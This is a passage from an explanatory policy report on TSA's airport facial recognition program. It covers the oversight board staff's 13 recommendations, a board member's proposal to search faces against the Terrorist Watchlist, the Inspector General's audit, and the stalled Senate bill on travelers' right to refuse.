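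The staff did not assess how well the devices and networks would withstand a cyberattack, and a separate audit has since given some reason for concern. The Inspector General found weak controls over who could get into TSA's computer systems (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*). An attacker could have used the flaws to compromise networks and reach sensitive information. Kimery (2026), in *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, also described the weaknesses as serious. The findings concern TSA's information technology more broadly and do not show that anyone could break into a CAT-2 device. But they make it harder to assume that data is safe because it is on TSA's network, which matters most for the photos TSA keeps for testing.

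## What did the report recommend, and how was it received?

The board's staff made 13 recommendations for improving TSA's facial recognition program and did not ask the agency to stop it. As of December 2026, neither TSA nor DHS appears to have publicly accepted or rejected any of them. A Senate bill that would write travelers' right to refuse into law has made no progress since its sponsors introduced it in May 2025.

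### The 13 recommendations

The table groups the recommendations by purpose, next to the related problems from the staff's review.

| Purpose | Recommendations | Related problems | Public sign of action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the program | 1, 2, 5, 12 | No count of impostors caught, no comparison with officers | None known |
| Limit bias and open up vendors' algorithms | 3, 4 | Error rates differ between groups, software versions undisclosed | None known |
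| Inform the public | 6, 7 | No comprehensive privacy impact assessment, national program still called a "pilot" | None known |
| Handle complaints | 8 | No category for facial recognition on complaint forms | None known |
| Reduce and protect data | 9, 10, 13 | Longer storage in testing mode and in Touchless ID | None known |
| Settle the governing policy | 11 | DHS would not say whether Directive 026-11 still applied | None known; the directive's web page is marked as archived |

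After the report came out, Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* said it was unclear whether the leaders of TSA or DHS had accepted the findings, and it remains unclear. Their silence doesn't prove that they rejected the advice, because they could have changed some practices without announcing it. However, TSA could not have carried out the recommendations on informing the public without the changes being visible.

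The four recommendations on measurement affect how to judge the rest. Congress might reasonably accept some loss of privacy if CAT-2 devices catch many people with borrowed documents, but if they catch almost nobody, the case for the program rests mainly on speed. The Inspector General's audit may have partly answered how effective the devices are. Slashdot's *TSA's Airport Facial-Recognition Tech Faces Audit Probe* quotes Inspector General Joseph Cuffari as saying that the audit would determine how much the technology improves security screening and whether it protects privacy. His office has kept the detailed findings classified, so the public still has no figure for how many people the devices catch.

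Recommendation 3 would have DHS set accuracy standards for vendors to prevent differences in error rates between demographic groups (Whitford and Hughes, 2025, *US PCLOB staff urge accuracy standards for TSA facial recognition vendors*). This would give DHS a basis for refusing software that works badly for some travelers. However, a standard that limited only the ratio between groups' error rates could reject software with a small gap and accept software with a large one. As a made-up example, suppose DHS ruled that no group's false negative rate could be more than double another's. Software that failed 0.02% of one group and 0.05% of another would break the rule with a gap of 300 people per million, while software that failed 4% and 7% would pass with a gap of 30,000 per million. A sensible standard would therefore limit both the ratio and the absolute gap. It would also have to cover document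 reading and face capture, where DHS found larger gaps in its tests than NIST found in matching.

Recommendation 4 is about openness on vendors' algorithms, which would help outside researchers check the software that checkpoints use.

Recommendations 6 and 7, on informing the public, have become more pressing as TSA adds equipment. Liang (2026), in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, reported that TSA was introducing biometric e-gates, automated gates that check a traveler's identity. If these gates replace some of the work officers do, travelers will have fewer chances to ask whether they can refuse and will depend more on signs and published documents.

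Recommendation 8 calls for a proper complaint procedure, which would give TSA a more reliable count. The Algorithmic Justice League asked for a similar "dedicated biometrics complaint procedure" by December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*. There is no public sign that TSA met that date.

The 2026 audit found that TSA deleted routine photos promptly but had failed to control a vendor's access to document images. Neither finding shows that TSA followed recommendations 9, 10 and 13, because prompt deletion was already its policy before the staff wrote the recommendations, and the vendor problem suggests that data protection still needed work.

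Recommendation 11 asked DHS to put Directive 026-11 back on its website and confirm that it was controlling policy, or to issue a similar one. DHS doesn't seem to have done either. Illinois and Chicago have alleged in a lawsuit that DHS rescinded the directive on or before February 14, 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The directive was still on the department's website that day and disappeared shortly afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. These accounts could both be true, because DHS could have rescinded the directive before removing it from the website. But an allegation in a lawsuit is weaker evidence than a statement from DHS would be.

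According to *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026), travelers could still decline the photo in late November 2026, almost certainly without serious consequences. This fits the staff's view that the program should remain voluntary, but travelers could already decline before the report came out, so it doesn't show that TSA acted on the report.

### Beth Williams's separate statement

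Beth Williams, the board's only remaining member, released the staff report and wrote a separate statement. She made four points:

- TSA should keep the program voluntary.
- TSA should compare the performance of machines with that of human officers.
- The system should produce fewer false negatives.
- The government should study matching travelers' faces against the Terrorist Watchlist.

The first two points fit easily with the staff's work. The third is useful only if TSA holds the false positive rate steady, since it could otherwise meet the goal by lowering the threshold.

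The fourth point, which concerns the Terrorist Watchlist, is the most consequential. TSA already compares the names and birth dates in flight reservations with this federal list of known and suspected terrorists, but does not search it by face. The Washington Times (2025) presented searching by face as an important tool that TSA might be leaving unused.

### How a watchlist search would change the system

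CAT-2 currently checks whether a traveler is the person on the document. A watchlist search would need one-to-many matching to check whether the traveler is among the people the government suspects, and a match would count against the traveler instead of confirming their identity.

A watchlist search would also reverse the effects of the two kinds of error. A false negative would miss a suspect, and a false positive would cause an officer to stop an innocent person as a possible terrorist, which is much worse than a second look at a driver's license.

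A search of watchlist photos could catch a suspect whom other checks miss, provided the government had a good enough picture of him. Name checks fail when he travels under another name, and one-to-one matching does not help if he has a convincing forged ID with his own photo on it. Supporters of the search can also point out that Williams asked for a study, which could measure the benefit before anyone used the search on the public.

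The civil liberties objection is that TSA would search every photographed traveler for a connection to terrorism, though almost none of them would have given it reason for suspicion. People can be put on the watchlist without a criminal conviction, and many have no easy way to find out or to challenge it. Once the system existed, officials could also add other lists. Directive 026-11 says that DHS does not use face recognition for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". If the directive is still in force, a search of this kind would at least come close to breaking that commitment.

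Scale is a further problem. The watchlist covers more than a million people, although the government probably lacks a usable photo of many of them. At a false positive rate of one in 10 million comparisons, a gallery of a million faces would give each traveler about a 9.5% chance of a false match:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

That would be unworkable, so TSA would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more suspects, or a much smaller gallery. A gallery of the few thousand people the government considers most dangerous would be more practical, but it would do less to justify photographing everyone.

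Williams's first and fourth points are also in tension. If the program is voluntary, a suspect who knows about the search can decline the photo. The search might still catch a few suspects who do not know about it or do not think to refuse, but the people it is most meant to catch would have the strongest reason to opt out. TSA would then be under pressure either to require the photo or to treat refusal as suspicious, and if it treated refusal as suspicious, the choice would be mostly nominal. Any study of the idea should therefore estimate how well the search works when suspects can opt out, because assuming that everyone takes part would overstate the benefit of the voluntary program Williams said she wanted.

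### Reassurance or warning

Journalists drew different conclusions from the staff report. The Washington Times described it as "a relatively clean bill of health" and said the technology was strikingly effective and largely immune to abuse. The Record led with the need for more transparency and better procedures to protect passengers' data and improve accuracy. Biometric Update read it as support for lawmakers who wanted to restrict TSA, and quoted the staff's phrase "full public disclosure and debate".

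Both the reassuring account and the warning are based on the staff report. The reassuring account relies on the high match rates, the quick deletion of routine photos, the officer's ability to override the machine, and travelers' ability to refuse. The warning relies on the missing privacy impact assessment, the compliance review that never took place, the uncertain status of the directive, and the lack of evidence on security. The report is mostly reassuring about whether the checkpoints mistreat large numbers of people today, but it identifies very little that would prevent misuse later.

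The Washington Times somewhat overstated two points. Its claim that facial recognition can match faces with documents better than human screeners may well be true, but it rests on research done away from the checkpoint, since TSA has never compared the two there. Its phrase "largely immune to abuse" was too strong even in May 2025, because the main protection was a policy that DHS would not confirm. In hindsight, the vendor's access to document images makes the phrase look even less justified.

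### The senators' letter

On November 20, 2024, before the staff finished its report, a bipartisan group of 12 senators asked the DHS Inspector General to evaluate the program. They warned that hundreds of airports would soon use the technology without an independent evaluation of its precision, according to a Gizmodo article excerpted by Dissent (2024) in *Senators Say TSA's Facial Recognition Program Is Out of Control*. By then, NIST had tested the suppliers' algorithms but not the installed equipment, and DHS's own tests were not independent.

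The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) replied on January 29, 2025, that it had considered the senators' concerns in planning its work. Nextgov reported that Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee also requested a review from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Critics doubted that Cuffari would be tough on TSA. Biometric Update's *New TSA facial recognition audit faces skepticism* noted allegations that he had withheld important oversight reports. His office later publicly reported a significant weakness in the protection of passenger data, which is evidence against a whitewash. But because the details are classified, doubt remains about what else the auditors found.

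### The Traveler Privacy Protection Act

Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted Congress to set the rules itself. Their 2023 bill would have barred TSA from using facial recognition without explicit permission from Congress. They introduced a milder version, the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, on May 8, 2025, the day before the staff report came out. Two other Democrats and two other Republicans joined them as sponsors.

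The new bill would let TSA continue the program under conditions. TSA would by default check the IDs of passengers outside trusted traveler programs such as PreCheck without using biometrics, according to the bill summary site PolicyRisk. It could use facial recognition on them only with their express consent before each use. The bill would also require signs telling passengers about their right to refuse. EPIC (2025), which endorsed the bill, explained that it would forbid TSA from treating people worse for refusing or from using the technology for anything beyond verifying identity at checkpoints. That limit on use seems to rule out the watchlist search that Williams wanted the government to study.

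The bill goes further on consent than the staff, who reached no conclusion on whether travelers should have to opt in. But it could hinder the measurement the staff wanted. TSA could keep face images for testing for up to 90 days, but only from trusted traveler identity checks in separate, clearly marked areas. PreCheck members are unlikely to be typical of all passengers, so if the bill has no other testing exception, TSA would struggle to measure how CAT-2 performs on ordinary travelers unless it relied on paid volunteers.

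Sen. John Kennedy's office (2025) argued that TSA was invading travelers' privacy without making clear that they could refuse. Merkley's office also warned that TSA planned to expand to more than 430 airports and eventually make the scans mandatory. TSA's own statements conflict on whether it plans to make them mandatory, but a statute would bind the agency either way.

Airline trade groups, travel organizations and airport associations jointly urged lawmakers to oppose the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. The bill would make traditional ID checks the default again while TSA is trying to modernize its checkpoints. The industry has an obvious interest in short lines, and asking for consent does take time. Suppose the question added three seconds for each of 850 million passengers a year:

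850,000,000 × 3 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 708,000 hours

That is about the working time of 340 full-time officers, though the true figure would be lower because the rule would not cover PreCheck members. The added work would be small for an agency with tens of thousands of screeners, but the delays would be uneven. At a checkpoint already at capacity, three extra seconds per person add up along the whole line, so the industry's concern is more convincing for busy mornings at large airports than for the system as a whole.

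TSA does not appear to have published a detailed argument against the bill. The Blaze Media opinion column *The same people who took your shoes now want your face* said that TSA leaders were fighting it, and Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* wrote that agencies appeared to be mobilizing against it. The administration argued more broadly that facial recognition cuts bureaucracy and modernizes air travel, which is a reason to have the technology available but doesn't explain why TSA should not have to ask passengers first.

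The Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up the bill on July 30, 2025, but postponed the session. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Merkley promised to keep pushing for the committee to consider it. As of September 1, 2026, LegiScan's *US SB1691* still listed the bill as pending in committee, with no action since its introduction. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

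In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other House Democrats reintroduced a broader bill that would prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026) unless Congress explicitly authorized it (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). This much stricter bill, which has no Republican sponsors, has little chance in this Congress if a bipartisan bill that leaves TSA's cameras in place cannot get out of committee.

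### Civil liberties groups

In 2020, EPIC asked the board to recommend that the government suspend its use of facial recognition pending further review. The staff report, which came out five years later, did not go that far. In its response, EPIC emphasized the report's calls for a voluntary program, more transparency and better oversight.

In The Record's article on the staff report, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also said that Congress needed to act, and pointed to a lack of evidence. In July 2025 the ACLU, EPIC, Fight for the Future and the Project on Government Oversight backed the Merkley-Kennedy bill in a joint letter, writing that TSA's deployment had been "subject to little oversight and few legal safeguards" (EPIC, 2025). Their support suggests that they thought an enforceable right to refuse was worth having even if the cameras stayed, though it does not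 mean that they have given up on stronger limits.

The privacy site Papers, Please! objected in *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) that the bill would authorize TSA to verify passengers' identities and to photograph those who do not show an approved document. While limiting TSA's use of facial recognition, the bill would also give the agency a firmer legal basis for checking identities. This objection will carry most weight with people who think passengers should be able to fly within the country without showing ID. For those who accept ID checks, a statutory right to refuse facial recognition is still an improvement on a policy that DHS can withdraw.

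The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has focused on the audit. Its October 2026 post, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), contrasts the auditors' findings with TSA's statement that it is "committed to protecting traveler privacy".

The Algorithmic Justice League went furthest, calling for a halt to allow public deliberation. It listed the board among the bodies whose concerns justified one. The board's staff raised many of the same concerns but concluded that TSA should fix the problems while the program continued. That approach keeps whatever security and speed the system provides, but it gives TSA little reason to hurry, and 19 months later there is no public sign that TSA has carried out any of the recommendations. A halt would put pressure on TSA to produce the missing evidence, but it would also send every traveler back to officers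 comparing faces by eye, and nobody has measured how well they do that at a checkpoint either.
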